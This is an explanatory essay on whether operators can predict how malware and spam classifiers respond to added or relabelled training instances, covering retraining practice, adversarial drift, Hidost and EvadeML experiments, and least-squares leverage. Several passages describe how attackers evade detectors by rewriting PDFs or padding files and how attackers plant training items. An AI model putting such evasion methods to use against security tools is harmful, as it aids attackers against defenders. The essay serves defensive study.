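# Whether operators can predict how a learned classifier will react to added or relabelled training instances

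## How a security classifier is trained, corrected and retrained

A security classifier is a program that sorts items such as files, emails or network flows into malicious and benign, using a rule learned from labelled examples rather than written by a programmer. Antivirus products, spam filters and intrusion detectors contain such programs. The operator, the person or team who runs the classifier, reviews its verdicts and maintains its training set, the collection of examples from which it learns the rule. Each example, or training instance, consists of a description of an item and a label. When the classifier misses an attack or blocks something harmless, the operator usually can't rewrite the rule directly, and instead adds, removes or relabels a training instance and retrains the classifier. How well the operator can predict the result depends on how training works, and affects how far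 to trust the classifier.

### From file to verdict

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides 3.2 million files for malware research, along with working detectors whose pipeline shows the usual stages. To examine a Windows program, software first converts it, without running it, into a list of 2,568 numbers called features. These record, among other things, the file's size, how often each byte value occurs in it, whether its text matches any of 76 telltale patterns, how many certificates came with its digital signature, and what errors occurred when the software parsed it. The detector uses only this list, so it treats two programs with identical features the same way, whatever they do when run.

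A model turns an item's features into a single score, which is higher for items that look more malicious. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a software library that builds decision trees. Each tree routes the file through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features and contributes a small amount to the score. Training adds trees over 500 rounds. A linear model, which is simpler, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the products.

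In the last stage, the classifier labels a file "malicious" if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises the false positive rate, the share of benign files labelled malicious. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector that caught 94.48% of the malware in their test files at a false positive rate of 1%. They note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. On a network that handles a million benign files a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore tend to choose a target false positive rate first and then adjust the threshold to meet it, according to Raff, Filar and Holt (2020) in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*.

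### Training as a compromise

Most training procedures search for the model that makes a certain total as small as possible. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the standard form. For a training set $D$ of items $x$ with labels $y$, the procedure picks the model $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(y, f(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\rho(f).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's output on an item departs from the item's label. The other term is regularisation, in which the function $\rho$ measures the model's complexity and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily that complexity counts. Without regularisation, a model can fit accidents of its training set, such as an odd word that occurred in a single spam email.

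Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, used a version of this formula. Their detector is a logistic regression, a linear model with weights $w$ and score $w \cdot x$. Labels are $+1$ for malicious and $-1$ for benign, and the loss on an instance is $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x))$. For a malicious file, the loss is about 0.05 at a score of 3, 0.69 at 0, and 3.05 at $-3$. The regularisation term is half the sum of the squared weights. They also multiplied the loss on benign files by 0.16 and the loss on malicious files by 0.0048, so a mistake on a benign file adds about 33 times as much to the total loss as the same mistake on malware.

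Because the procedure minimises a sum and all the instances share one set of weights, the model is a compromise among them. Raising the weight of a feature lowers the loss on malicious files that have the feature but raises it on benign files that also have it. Training settles where any small change that lowers the loss on one instance would raise the rest of the sum, including the regularisation term, by at least as much. The trained model can therefore still give a training instance a different label from the one it was trained with. Tree ensembles and neural networks have other adjustable parts in place of these weights, but training them involves the same trade-off between instances.

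Miller and colleagues combined a few labels from expert reviewers with many less reliable labels from antivirus scanners. They expected the scanner labels to overwhelm the reviewers' labels unless the reviewers' labels got special treatment, so they gave a weight of 10 to every file that a reviewer had declared benign. They explain that a benign file on the malicious side of the model's boundary needs a particularly high weight to change the verdict, so a correct label in the training set may not be enough to produce a correct verdict.

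### Why the training set keeps changing

In security, new items often differ from the training set because attackers adapt, although many learning methods assume that the two will be similar. This change over time is called concept drift, or drift. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2023) cites two measures of its speed: 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, and 30% of the Windows malware released daily may belong to unknown families. A family is a group of malicious items with a common origin or code base.

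Joyce and colleagues trained their detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It performed well overall but worse on 2,709 malware files from 75 families that were absent from the training set. On that smaller test it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines detection with precision, while comparable detectors scored above 0.99 on the full test set. Part of the drop occurred because malware made up under 1% of the smaller test but half of the full one, so each false alarm lowered the score more. Joyce and colleagues still conclude that new families are harder to detect than new versions of old ones.

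Labels change over time, as files do. Joyce and colleagues labelled their collection using the results of about 70 antivirus products. They called a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, called it malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and discarded the cases in between. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product had flagged at first. In the data that Miller and colleagues studied, 29.6% of the files with more than one scan gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. Relabelling based on scan results therefore mostly changes benign labels to malicious. Waiting for these corrections lowers detection in the meantime. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Miller and colleagues' detector caught 72% of malware when trained with the labels available at the time, and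 91% when trained with labels collected months later.

According to *Trident* (2026), the predominant remedy for drift is to retrain the classifier periodically after adding a selection of new items that experts have labelled. Expert labels are scarce. A typical analyst can review about 80 samples a day (*SEED*, 2026), while one antivirus company cited by Miller and colleagues received more than 300,000 files a day. Choosing carefully what to review makes up for much of this scarcity. Miller and colleagues raised detection from 72% to 77% with 10 reviews a day and to 89% with 80, although they simulated the reviewer using labels from much later scans. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), most selection methods kept a detector close to full performance with labels for only 10% of incoming files, and the effect of each label matters more when a detector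 relies on so few.

### The operator's loop in practice

Stalwart, a mail server with a built-in spam filter, has unusually complete public documentation of the loop. Its classifier is a logistic regression, and its developers justify this choice partly by the "predictable behavior" of linear models. The features listed in the *Overview* include words in the subject and body, properties of the header, and the domains of the sender and of any links. The model turns their weighted sum into a probability of spam. A probability of 0.85 or more adds 8 points to the message's overall spam score, one below 0.15 subtracts 8, and five bands in between add or subtract less.

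A user corrects the classifier by moving spam from the inbox to the Junk folder, and the server stores the message as a training instance labelled "spam". Moving a message out of Junk, except into Trash, creates an instance labelled "ham" (legitimate mail). Verdicts do not change immediately. According to Stalwart's *Training*, training runs every 12 hours by default, provided that the server holds at least 100 instances of each kind. Training uses two forms of regularisation, according to Stalwart's *Hyperparameters*. One pushes the weights of rarely useful features to zero, and the other shrinks large weights.

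An administrator can create or delete a stored instance but cannot modify it, so to change a label they must delete the message and upload it again with the other label. SpamAssassin, another spam filter, does this automatically. When a user resubmits a message with the opposite label, the program reverses what it had learned from the message and then learns it again with the new label, according to its *sa-learn* documentation.

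"Retraining" covers two procedures. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) distinguishes a cold start, in which the developer discards the old model and trains a new one on the whole training set, from a warm start, in which the developer continues training the existing model on the new labels. Stalwart's scheduled runs are warm starts that use the instances added since the previous run, plus some older ones to keep spam and ham in balance. A separate task trains again on everything the server has kept, which by default is 180 days of messages. Deleting an old instance can therefore have little effect until an administrator starts that task, because the existing weights already reflect the deleted instance. A neural-network plugin for SpamAssassin combines the two procedures by adjusting the network after each message it learns and, by default, rebuilding the network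 in full after every 100 messages.

Microsoft no longer supports such a loop in Purview, its data protection and compliance suite, whose classifiers sort documents by type. In the process described in Microsoft's *How to retrain a classifier in content explorer*, a customer's own classifier retrained automatically after 30 items of feedback, and the customer could compare the old and new predictions before publishing the new version. Microsoft now advises customers, in *Trainable Classifiers*, to remove a published classifier that needs improvement and start over with larger sample sets.

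Corrections took even longer at the corporate antivirus vendors that Raff and colleagues described in 2020. When customers reported false alarms, the vendor encouraged them to use an allowlist, and it sent out a new model once a quarter that "hopefully" fixed the problem. An allowlist exempts a file by its hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents. The operator knows exactly what an entry will do, but the exemption stops working once anyone edits the file. New models did not always help. Raff and colleagues collected 58 harmless Office files, most of them from two widely used financial tools, that a production detector regularly flagged through several versions of its model. Changing the threshold enough to clear these files would have meant calling almost every file benign.

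### The response to an edit

Write $f(D)$ for the model that training produces from the set $D$, and $f(D)(x)$ for the score it gives to an item $x$. An edit turns $D$ into a new set $D'$. The response at $x$ is the change in score after retraining:

$$R(x) = f(D')(x) - f(D)(x).$$

The item $x$ can be the edited instance or any other item the classifier might receive. Spillover is the part of the response that occurs on items other than the edited one. If the edit changes the label of an item $z$ from $y$ to $y'$, then $D'$ is $D$ with $(z,y)$ replaced by $(z,y')$. Relabelling is therefore one removal and one addition, which is how Stalwart's administrators and SpamAssassin carry it out.

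Operators mostly see verdicts, and a verdict changes only when the score crosses the threshold. By default, SpamAssassin's neural-network plugin treats scores above 0.6 as spam and scores below 0.4 as ham. Suppose an email scores 0.35, the operator labels it as spam, and it scores 0.55 after retraining. The response is $+0.20$, in the right direction, but the email still doesn't count as spam. An unrelated email at 0.59 needs a response of only $+0.02$ to count as spam. An item's verdict can also change without its score moving, if the operator resets the threshold after retraining to keep the false positive rate on target.

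Whether the operator can predict the classifier's response is four separate questions, and the same classifier can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Does the edited instance get its new label? A classifier for which the answer is yes has the property of responsiveness. The weights that Miller and colleagues gave to reviewed files were an attempt to secure it.

2. Which way do other scores move? This asks for the sign of $R(x)$. An operator who adds a new piece of ransomware to the training set presumably expects similar programs to score higher, and would want to know if some of them will score lower.

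3. How far does the effect reach? Some spillover is the point of training, since a label that corrected a single file would do no more than an allowlist entry. It becomes a problem when an edit about one kind of malicious activity changes the detection of other kinds. A classifier in which that does not happen has the property of isolation. Stalwart gives up some control over reach by design. All users of a server share one set of weights, with a smaller personal adjustment for each account, so one user's label shifts the scores of everyone's mail. The server also assigns words to a fixed number of weights, about a million by default, and two unrelated words occasionally land on the same one.

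4. Would a second training run give the same result? The notation $f(D)$ presumes that the training set alone determines the model. With a warm start, the model also depends on the order in which labels arrived. Many procedures draw random numbers too: in an earlier version of Stalwart's *Training*, a random draw decides which older messages stay in the reserve that balances spam and ham. An operator who retrains once after an edit then sees a single draw of the response, and some of the change may be run-to-run variation that would have appeared with no edit at all.

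## Why operators want to foresee what a correction will do

In their 2013 paper *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Alex Kantchelian and eight colleagues argued that a security classifier should be responsive, meaning that after retraining it should give each edited instance the operator's label. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Whether operators should insist on responsiveness, and should also want to predict the rest of the classifier's response, depends on what they use corrections for and how much they can learn just by measuring the retrained classifier's accuracy.

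### The argument from adversarial drift

Baqazi, in lecture slides on *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, writes $X_t(x)$ for the probability of encountering item $x$ at time $t$. Drift is a change in $X_t$ over time. In security, attackers cause much of this change on purpose, sometimes to evade the current classifier immediately and sometimes to make later evasion easier, for instance by planting items that they expect the operator to add to the training set.

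Training a model once, testing it and leaving it in place fails under these conditions. The operator has to keep adding and correcting instances, and each retraining produces the next model in a series $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ A responsive classifier satisfies $H_t(x_i) = c(x_i)$, where $c(x_i)$ is the correct label of a training instance $x_i$. If the retrained model still misclassifies an instance the operator has just labelled, the attack that prompted the correction can continue.

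More recent work supports the premise that someone must keep curating the training data. *ADAPT* (2025) lists new features, programming interfaces and coding practices among the changes that degrade malware detectors, and finds that no choice of features has made a detector immune. Because human labels are expensive, it pursues self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels for new items. This reduces the work of curation, but a classifier that is confidently wrong about a new attack will also label it wrongly. Correcting that error requires a label from another source, and adding that label must change the classifier's prediction.

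Kantchelian's later thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, describes a "permanent arms race" between attackers and the people who maintain detectors, and presents a program that does part of the maintainers' work. The program repeatedly constructs items that evade the current set of decision trees, then adds a corrective sub-classifier to the set. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, the resulting trees were five times less susceptible to evasion than ordinary ones.

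### Why designers neglect responsiveness

According to Baqazi, designers overlook responsiveness for two reasons. The first is fear of overfitting. A classifier that gives every training instance its assigned label has often memorised chance patterns in the training set and so will do badly on new items. The second is that labels are unreliable. A classifier that fits every label also fits the wrong ones, including any that an attacker has planted.

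People who worry about overfitting treat each training instance only as evidence about future items. In security, the classifier will often see the same instance again, such as a malicious file that an attacker is sending to thousands of machines. Baqazi's slides conclude that for a high-impact instance like that, zero training error just means classifying it correctly. An operator can therefore ask for responsiveness only on the instances that matter most and accept the usual compromise on the rest. Overfitting is still a concern, since forcing a model to fit an unusual instance may make it less accurate on others.

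The worry about labels is harder to dismiss, since many of the early "benign" labels in the data of Miller and colleagues were probably wrong. But those labels came in bulk from antivirus scanners, whereas an operator makes far fewer corrections and someone has usually looked at the item. Miller, who also co-wrote the 2013 paper, later used this difference by giving some reviewed files more weight. A classifier can be responsive to checked labels without being responsive to all labels. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a responsive classifier will reproduce them, but the operator then has a good chance of tracing the bad verdict to the bad label.

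### Blocklist entries and relabelled instances

Operators already know in advance what a change to a blocklist will do. Adding an entry stops one file and doesn't affect how any other file is treated. Deleting the entry restores the earlier behaviour exactly.

Relabelling an instance and retraining offers none of these assurances, and even reversing the edit may not bring back the earlier model.

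The blocklist is predictable because it does not generalise, and attackers can exploit that. Abusnaina (2022), in *Studying the Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection Models*, tested 64 commercial detection engines on malware for internet-connected devices, before and after adding meaningless bytes to the end of each file, which do not affect what the program does. More than half of the engines did worse after the change. One engine's detection rate fell from 98.33% to 23.5% and another's from 80.61% to 4.04%. Abusnaina suggests that the padding disrupted signatures, the fixed patterns by which an engine recognises known files. An operator who depended on blocklist entries would have to write a new one for every trivial variant.

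Operators who switch to a learned classifier can make corrections that catch variants, but they no longer know which other files a correction will catch. Kantchelian and colleagues proposed restoring some of that certainty by wrapping the classifier in a blocklist and an allowlist, a design discussed in a later section.

### What operators lose without foresight

The most immediate problem for operators who can't foresee what a correction will do is that they can't be sure it will work. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports corrections to several classifiers of PDF files, a common carrier of malicious code. One was SL2013, the first version of a classifier now called Hidost. The researchers ran EvadeML, which rewrites malicious PDFs until a classifier passes them as benign, on 40 malicious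 files. They added the successful rewrites to the training set as malware, retrained the classifier, and attacked the new model in the same way.

Ten rounds of retraining reduced the number of test files EvadeML could get past the classifier from 84 out of 100 to 4. But the first few rounds were "clearly insufficient", and the attack showed significant signs of failing only after six. An operator who gave up after three rounds would have wrongly concluded that retraining was useless.

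Tong and colleagues also tried a less demanding correction, in which they altered the features directly instead of rewriting files. This retraining had very different results on classifiers for the same task. SL2013 withstood EvadeML on 62% of the test files, Hidost withstood it on 70%, and PDFRate, which uses a file's metadata and contents, withstood it on 100%.

Operators also lose the ability to trace a failure to its cause. Suppose analysts review 80 items a day and the operator retrains once a week, so each new model reflects 560 new edits. On Monday the classifier starts to block a customer's invoices. The cause could be a single edit, a combination of edits, a reset threshold, or variation between training runs. Testing each edit by leaving it out and retraining would take 560 training runs, and testing every pair would take another 156,520. The operator may well go back to last week's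 model and lose all of that week's useful corrections, or put the invoices on an allowlist without fixing the cause.

Without foresight, operators also have less information for choosing what to label. Ideally, an analyst with time for 80 reviews would review the items whose labels would improve the most verdicts. Most methods for choosing items rely on a substitute, such as how close an item's score is to the threshold. A score near the threshold means the classifier is unsure about the item, but it doesn't show how labelling the item would affect other verdicts. This loss seems smaller than the other two, because most of the substitutes tested in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* worked well on average.

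### The case for relying on measured accuracy

That result suggests a general reply to Kantchelian and colleagues, which is that operators can retrain, measure the new classifier on items it did not train on, and deploy it if it does better, without having to foresee the response to each edit. The measurement includes all interaction and spillover effects on the test items, however hard they were to predict.

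Miller and colleagues' work is good evidence for this view. In their simulation, 80 reviews a day cut the share of malware that got through by about three-fifths, without anyone having to predict the effect of any single review.

Miller's thesis, *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, describes the system behind such results. The system divides time into retraining periods, and in each period it uses the current model and outside information about new files to choose which ones to send to a reviewer. In tests on more than a million files collected over two and a half years, sending a small fraction for review appreciably improved detection.

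These figures justify a policy of paying for reviews, but approving a particular retrained model is a separate decision. Miller and colleagues compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate, so their comparison could not show which benign files the classifier blocked. Their rate of 0.5% means 5,000 false alarms per million benign files. After retraining, all 5,000 could fall on different files, including a program that every employee uses, without changing the reported rate.

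The choice of test items also matters. Kantchelian and colleagues split a malware collection at mid-April, with about 60,000 malicious files in each period, and trained support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest margin they can find. Baqazi concludes that evaluators should respect the order in which files appeared and avoid random cross-validation. That method mixes old and new files in both training and test sets, which lets the classifier train on attacks it would not yet have seen in use.

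### Retraining the Hidost classifier

An experiment with Hidost shows how badly accuracy on a test set can mislead. Hidost classifies PDFs by their structure, using as features the paths from a document's root to the objects inside it, such as pages and scripts. In a conference talk, *Classifiers Under Attack*, Evans (2016) reported that a program called EvadeML had found a variant that evaded Hidost for every one of 500 malicious PDFs. EvadeML starts from a malicious PDF and randomly deletes objects, replaces them with objects copied from benign PDFs, or inserts such objects. It opens each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader inside a virtual machine and discards those that have lost their malicious behaviour. It then keeps the remaining variants that Hidost scores as least suspicious and changes them further.

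Evans then retrained Hidost in two ways, once without and once with new benign files.

| | Original | Retrained without new benign files | Retrained with new benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.9983 |
| Files missed, out of 250 malicious files not used in training | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| False positive rate on a set of benign files | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Success rate of the evasion attack | 100% | 49% | 100% |

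After the first retraining, the classifier missed fewer malicious files, and the attack succeeded only half as often. But it also classified 77% of a set of benign files as malicious, which would make it unusable. Adding new benign files to the training set fixed the false positives, but the attack went back to succeeding every time. Test accuracy alone would have given an operator no reason to prefer any of the three models.

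The slides do not explain the false positives, but they may come from the objects that the attack inserted. One sequence of 85 changes, which worked on 198 of the 500 files, added metadata, display preferences and a page-size entry, all of which also appear in ordinary documents. A classifier retrained on many files that contain these objects and are labelled as malware can learn to treat the objects as signs of malice. Adding new benign files with the same objects would weaken that association, but would also make the objects useful to attackers again. Testing probably missed the problem because the benign test files resembled those already in the training set.

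In a later talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Evans (2017) gave false positive rates for two sets of benign files. Both rates were zero for the original Hidost, rose to 78% and 30% after one retraining, and reached 85% and 53% after a second. The size of the spillover therefore depended heavily on which benign files Evans looked at, and the second correction increased it on both sets.

All these results come from slides, which give few details of the procedure. Evans headed the 2016 table "(Probably) Doesn't Work" and noted that more experiments were in progress. In a full paper, Tong and colleagues reported much better results from retraining Hidost on EvadeML's variants. The retrained classifier withstood the attack on 98% of test files, up from 2%. On ordinary files, its area under the curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks malicious files above benign ones, stayed above 99.9%,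 and detection improved at false positive rates near zero.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain their different outcomes. Evans retrained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, while Tong and colleagues used a support vector machine. Tong and colleagues also took their benign training and test files from a single archive, so their test would not have exposed false alarms on other kinds of benign files. Retraining Hidost evidently can work, but an operator would still have needed to know beforehand which outcome to expect. Test accuracy could not have settled this, because it was excellent in both experiments.

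Tong and colleagues found a milder case of the same problem when they retrained Hidost with their less resource-intensive correction. The area under the curve remained above 99%, but detection dropped significantly at false positive rates below 1%, the range in which operators of malware detectors usually work.

### Malware that passes again

Retraining can also make a classifier mislabel items it used to label correctly. Abusnaina reports that actively retraining malware detectors creates a trade-off between performance on malicious and on benign items, and that some malware "revives" as a result, meaning that a later model labels it benign or assigns it to a different family. An operator who had already dealt with such a file would have no particular reason to check it again.

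Abusnaina traced files that reappeared on later dates and found that some of their family labels had changed on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Labels can also change for other reasons, such as new signatures or naming habits, so these changes alone do not prove that retraining was responsible. The engines also had their lowest average detection rate, about 12%, on malware from 2015 to 2018 rather than on the newest files. This would be expected if detectors become worse at detecting older threats, though the older files may also have been harder to detect from the start.

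Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such reversals because gains elsewhere can cancel them. Evans's 2017 talk includes an example from image recognition, although the change was to the input rather than the training set. Reducing pictures of handwritten digits to pure black and white lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.30% to 99.24%, a net loss of 6 images in 10,000. The classifier got 19 images wrong that it had previously classified correctly, while 13 others went from wrong to right. If the 19 were malicious files that an operator had already dealt with, the operator would want to know about each one.

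Measured accuracy can still be defended, because all of these failures showed up as soon as someone measured the right thing. Evans found the false positives by testing on more benign files, and an operator can check every new model against a list of important files. Comparing old and new verdicts before deployment, which a later section covers, builds on this approach. But operators cannot test everything, so they have to predict where spillover will occur when they choose extra tests. An operator who knew that EvadeML borrows objects from benign PDFs might have thought to test more benign PDFs, but one who saw only a batch of new files labelled "malicious" probably would not have.

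### Foresight and trust

Evans closed the 2017 talk with the slogan "Trust Requires Understanding", arguing that good results on test data do not carry over to attackers who adapt. On ordinary test files, PDFRate missed no malware and Hidost missed 0.56%, but against EvadeML both missed all of it. A record of good verdicts is a reason to trust a classifier while conditions stay the same, but when attackers change their methods, the operator also needs some reason to believe that corrections will work.

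Explanations of individual verdicts may not help operators foresee what a correction will do. *The Beautiful Lies of Machine Learning in Security*, an opinion article in the trade publication Dark Reading, argues that even when a product can show the reason for a verdict, analysts often find it unhelpful in responding to an alert, because the underlying features are "optimized for predictive power, not practical relevance to security analysts". Tong and colleagues give the example of a feature that records whether a PDF names an author. Malicious PDFs often don't, because their makers are lazy, but any attacker can fill in a name. An analyst who learns that a file looked suspicious because it had no author has a correct explanation of the verdict, but that explanation does not show whether labelling the next such file will help or will make the classifier misjudge legitimate documents that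 also lack an author.

Experts do not reliably predict how a change will affect a classifier either. Tong and colleagues made a version of PDFRate in which each feature records only whether a value is zero. The original withstood EvadeML on 2% of test files, while the simplified version withstood it on all of them without any retraining. The researchers counted this among their "great surprises".

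## How one label moves a linear classifier

Stalwart's developers valued predictability, and with a least-squares linear model an operator can calculate the exact response to a new label by hand. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between scores and labels. The linear detectors described so far use other losses, but it is easiest to see how one item's label affects the scores of others with least squares.

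### The hat matrix

Let $X$ be a table with one row of features for each training instance, including a constant feature of 1 for the intercept, and let $y$ list the labels, $-1$ for benign and $+1$ for malicious. Least squares then gives the training instances the scores

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}.$$

$H$ is called the "hat matrix" because it puts the hat on $y$. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. The entry $h_{ij}$ is how much the score of instance $i$ changes when the label of instance $j$ rises by one. Relabelling $j$ from benign to malicious raises its label by two, so the score of $i$ changes by $2h_{ij}$. The operator can calculate the change for an item outside the training set in the same way, using its features in place of those of instance $i$.

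$H$ depends on the features, not the labels, so an operator can calculate how a relabelling would change every score before an analyst has looked at the file. The combined effect of several relabellings is the sum of their individual effects, because each score is a weighted sum of the labels.

With one feature and an intercept, the entries have a simple form:

$$h_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{S}.$$

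Here $n$ is the number of training instances, $\bar x$ is the mean of the feature and $S$ is the sum of squared deviations from that mean. The first term shifts every score by the same amount. The second tilts the line, raising the scores of items on the same side of the mean as the relabelled instance and lowering those on the other side.

### Two corrections to five files

Suppose the single feature counts suspicious function calls in a file, and the training set holds five files with counts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. All five are labelled "benign", so every score is $-1$. The threshold is 0. The mean count is 2 and $S$ is 10. An analyst then finds that the files with 3 and 4 calls are malicious.

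| Calls in the file | Score before any edit | After relabelling only $x=4$ | After relabelling only $x=3$ | After relabelling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.4 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

Relabelling $x=4$ makes the classifier detect it. Its own entry in the hat matrix is $0.2 + 4/10 = 0.6$, so its score rises by 1.2, to 0.2. The same edit lowers the score of $x=0$ to $-1.4$, although there is no new evidence about files without suspicious calls. This happens because the line tilts up towards the new label at $x=4$, which lowers its other end.

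Relabelling only $x=3$ fails, because its score rises by just 0.6, to $-0.4$, and the classifier still classifies it as benign. The score of $x=4$, which the operator did not relabel, rises by 0.8, so an edit can move another item's score further than the edited item's. Lowering the threshold to $-0.5$ would flag both malicious files, but no threshold could flag $x=3$ without also flagging $x=4$, because the line slopes upwards.

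When the operator relabels both files, the score of $x=3$ rises to 0.4 and the classifier detects it. The two edits' effects on the score add exactly ($-1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4$), but neither edit alone is enough to change the verdict. An operator who relabels $x=3$ on Monday and $x=4$ on Tuesday will see no change in the verdict on $x=3$ until Tuesday, so Monday's correction will seem to have taken effect a day late. Edits can therefore interact in their effect on verdicts even when they do not interact in their effect on scores. A later section defines these interactions formally.

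### Leverage

The diagonal entry $h_{jj}$, called the leverage of instance $j$, determines whether a least-squares classifier responds to a relabelling of that instance. A benign instance with a score of $-1$ is classified as malicious after relabelling only if its leverage exceeds 0.5. In the example, the leverage is 0.6 at $x=4$ and 0.3 at $x=3$.

Leverages in a real training set are far smaller. Hoaglin and Welsch show that they average $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of weights. A linear model with an intercept and the 2,568 features that Joyce and colleagues used, trained on two million files, would have an average leverage of about 0.0013. Relabelling a typical file would raise its own score by 0.0026, which would change the verdict only if the score was already within 0.0026 of the threshold.

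Relabelling an instance has less effect when the training set contains copies of it. If $r$ training instances have identical features, each has a leverage of at most $1/r$. Relabelling one of 100 identical files moves its score by at most 0.02, because the other 99 still have the old label. Relabelling all 100 can move it by up to 2. When malware arrives in many near-identical copies, an operator probably has to correct the whole group.

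Leverage also limits spillover. Hoaglin and Welsch use the identity

$$h_{jj} = h_{jj}^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}^2,$$

which means that the squared effects on all other training instances sum to $h_{jj}(1-h_{jj})$. That quantity is never more than a quarter, so one relabelling cannot move any other training instance's score by more than 1. It falls to zero when the leverage is 1. In that case, as Hoaglin and Welsch put it, the model "dedicates a parameter" to the instance, fits its label exactly and leaves every other training score alone. Such an instance amounts to a blocklist or allowlist entry inside the classifier, and an operator can create one on purpose by adding a feature that only that file has. The limit does not cover items outside the training set, and a new file with extreme features can move much further.

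High-leverage instances can be hard to spot. In an example from Hoaglin and Welsch, specific gravity and moisture content predict the strength of ten wooden beams. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604, because it combines low gravity with low moisture, although neither measurement is extreme. Raising its recorded strength would lower the fitted strength of five of the other nine beams. A file could also have high leverage if each of its features looked ordinary but the combination was rare, and with thousands of features nobody would see this on a plot. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying special attention to any instance with more than twice the average leverage.

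When an instance is deleted rather than relabelled, the change in its score also depends on how badly the model fitted it. Deletion lowers the instance's own score by $h_{jj}r_j/(1-h_{jj})$, where $h_{jj}$ is its leverage and $r_j$ is its residual, the label minus the score. Beams 1 and 6 have residuals of almost the same size, 0.444 and 0.450. Deleting beam 1, which has a leverage of 0.418, changes its fitted strength by 0.319. Deleting beam 6, which has a leverage of 0.148, changes its fitted strength by 0.078.

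### A correct label that hides detected files

Now suppose the operator has corrected both files, so the labels are $-1, -1, -1, +1, +1$. The classifier gets all five right, with a score of 0.4 for $x=3$ and 1 for $x=4$. The analyst then finds another malicious file, this one with 14 suspicious calls, and the operator adds it to the training set with the correct label.

After retraining with the new, correctly labelled file, the classifier misses both of the files that the earlier corrections had enabled it to detect. The score of $x=3$ drops to about $-0.14$, and the score of $x=4$ drops to exactly 0, which is not above the threshold. The addition had looked like a harmless confirmation because the existing model already gave the new file a score of 7.

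The formula for adding an instance $c$ shows why. Write $g(x,x_c)$ for the expression that gave $h_{ij}$, computed from the five old instances. The response is

$$R(x) = \frac{g(x,x_c)}{1+g(x_c,x_c)}\,\big(y_c - f(x_c)\big).$$

The last factor is $1 - 7 = -6$. Squared loss penalises any distance from the label, even in the right direction, so the new instance pulls the line down towards 1. Because its count is so far from the others, $g(x_c,x_c)$ is 14.6 and the refitted line passes close to its label. At $x=3$ the response is $(1.4/15.6)\times(-6)$, or about $-0.54$.

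Lecture slides from the University of Toronto use this flaw to argue against least squares for classification, because when the label is 1, squared loss is larger for a score of 10 than for a score of 0. The example also shows that the effects of adding instances, unlike those of relabelling them, are not additive. A second copy of the file with 14 calls would lower the score of $x=3$ by only another 0.02, because the first copy has already changed the hat matrix.

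### Losses that ignore easy instances

Logistic regression and support vector machines largely remove this problem. Both depend on an instance's margin, which is its score multiplied by its label. The margin is positive when the classification is correct, and a larger positive margin means higher confidence.

In logistic regression, an instance with margin $m$ pulls the model towards its label with a strength of $1/(1+e^{m})$, the size of the loss's slope at that margin. The pull is 0.95 at a margin of $-3$, 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. At a margin of 7 it is below 0.001, so a confirmation like the file with 14 calls would move the model only very slightly, in the right direction.

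Changing an instance's label flips the sign of its margin, which removes a pull in one direction and adds a pull in the other. The sizes of these two pulls always sum to 1, however confident the model was about the instance. Regularisation and the other instances, chiefly those near the boundary, resist the change and determine how far the scores move. Because the boundary depends on the labels, the operator can no longer calculate responses from the features alone and must replace the hat matrix with approximate methods, which a later section covers.

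Instance weights also affect how strongly a relabelled file pulls on the classifier. Miller and colleagues' detector penalised mistakes on benign files far more heavily than mistakes on malware. Relabelling a file from benign to malicious when its score is $-3$ therefore produces a total initial pull of about 0.012, more than half of which comes from deleting the old benign label. Relabelling a file from malicious to benign when its score is $+3$ produces a pull of about 0.15, more than 12 times as strong. An operator of such a detector should expect corrections of false alarms to move it much more than corrections of missed malware.

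A support vector machine goes further and gives no loss at all to instances with a margin of 1 or more. Its score is a weighted sum over the training instances,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_j \le C,$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of two items (in a linear model, the sum of the products of their features), $b$ is the intercept, and $C$ sets the penalty for margins below 1. Training sorts the instances into groups by margin:

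- Instances with a margin above 1 have a weight $\alpha_j$ of zero and no influence on the score.
- Those with a margin of exactly 1 usually have a weight between zero and $C$, and hold the boundary in place.
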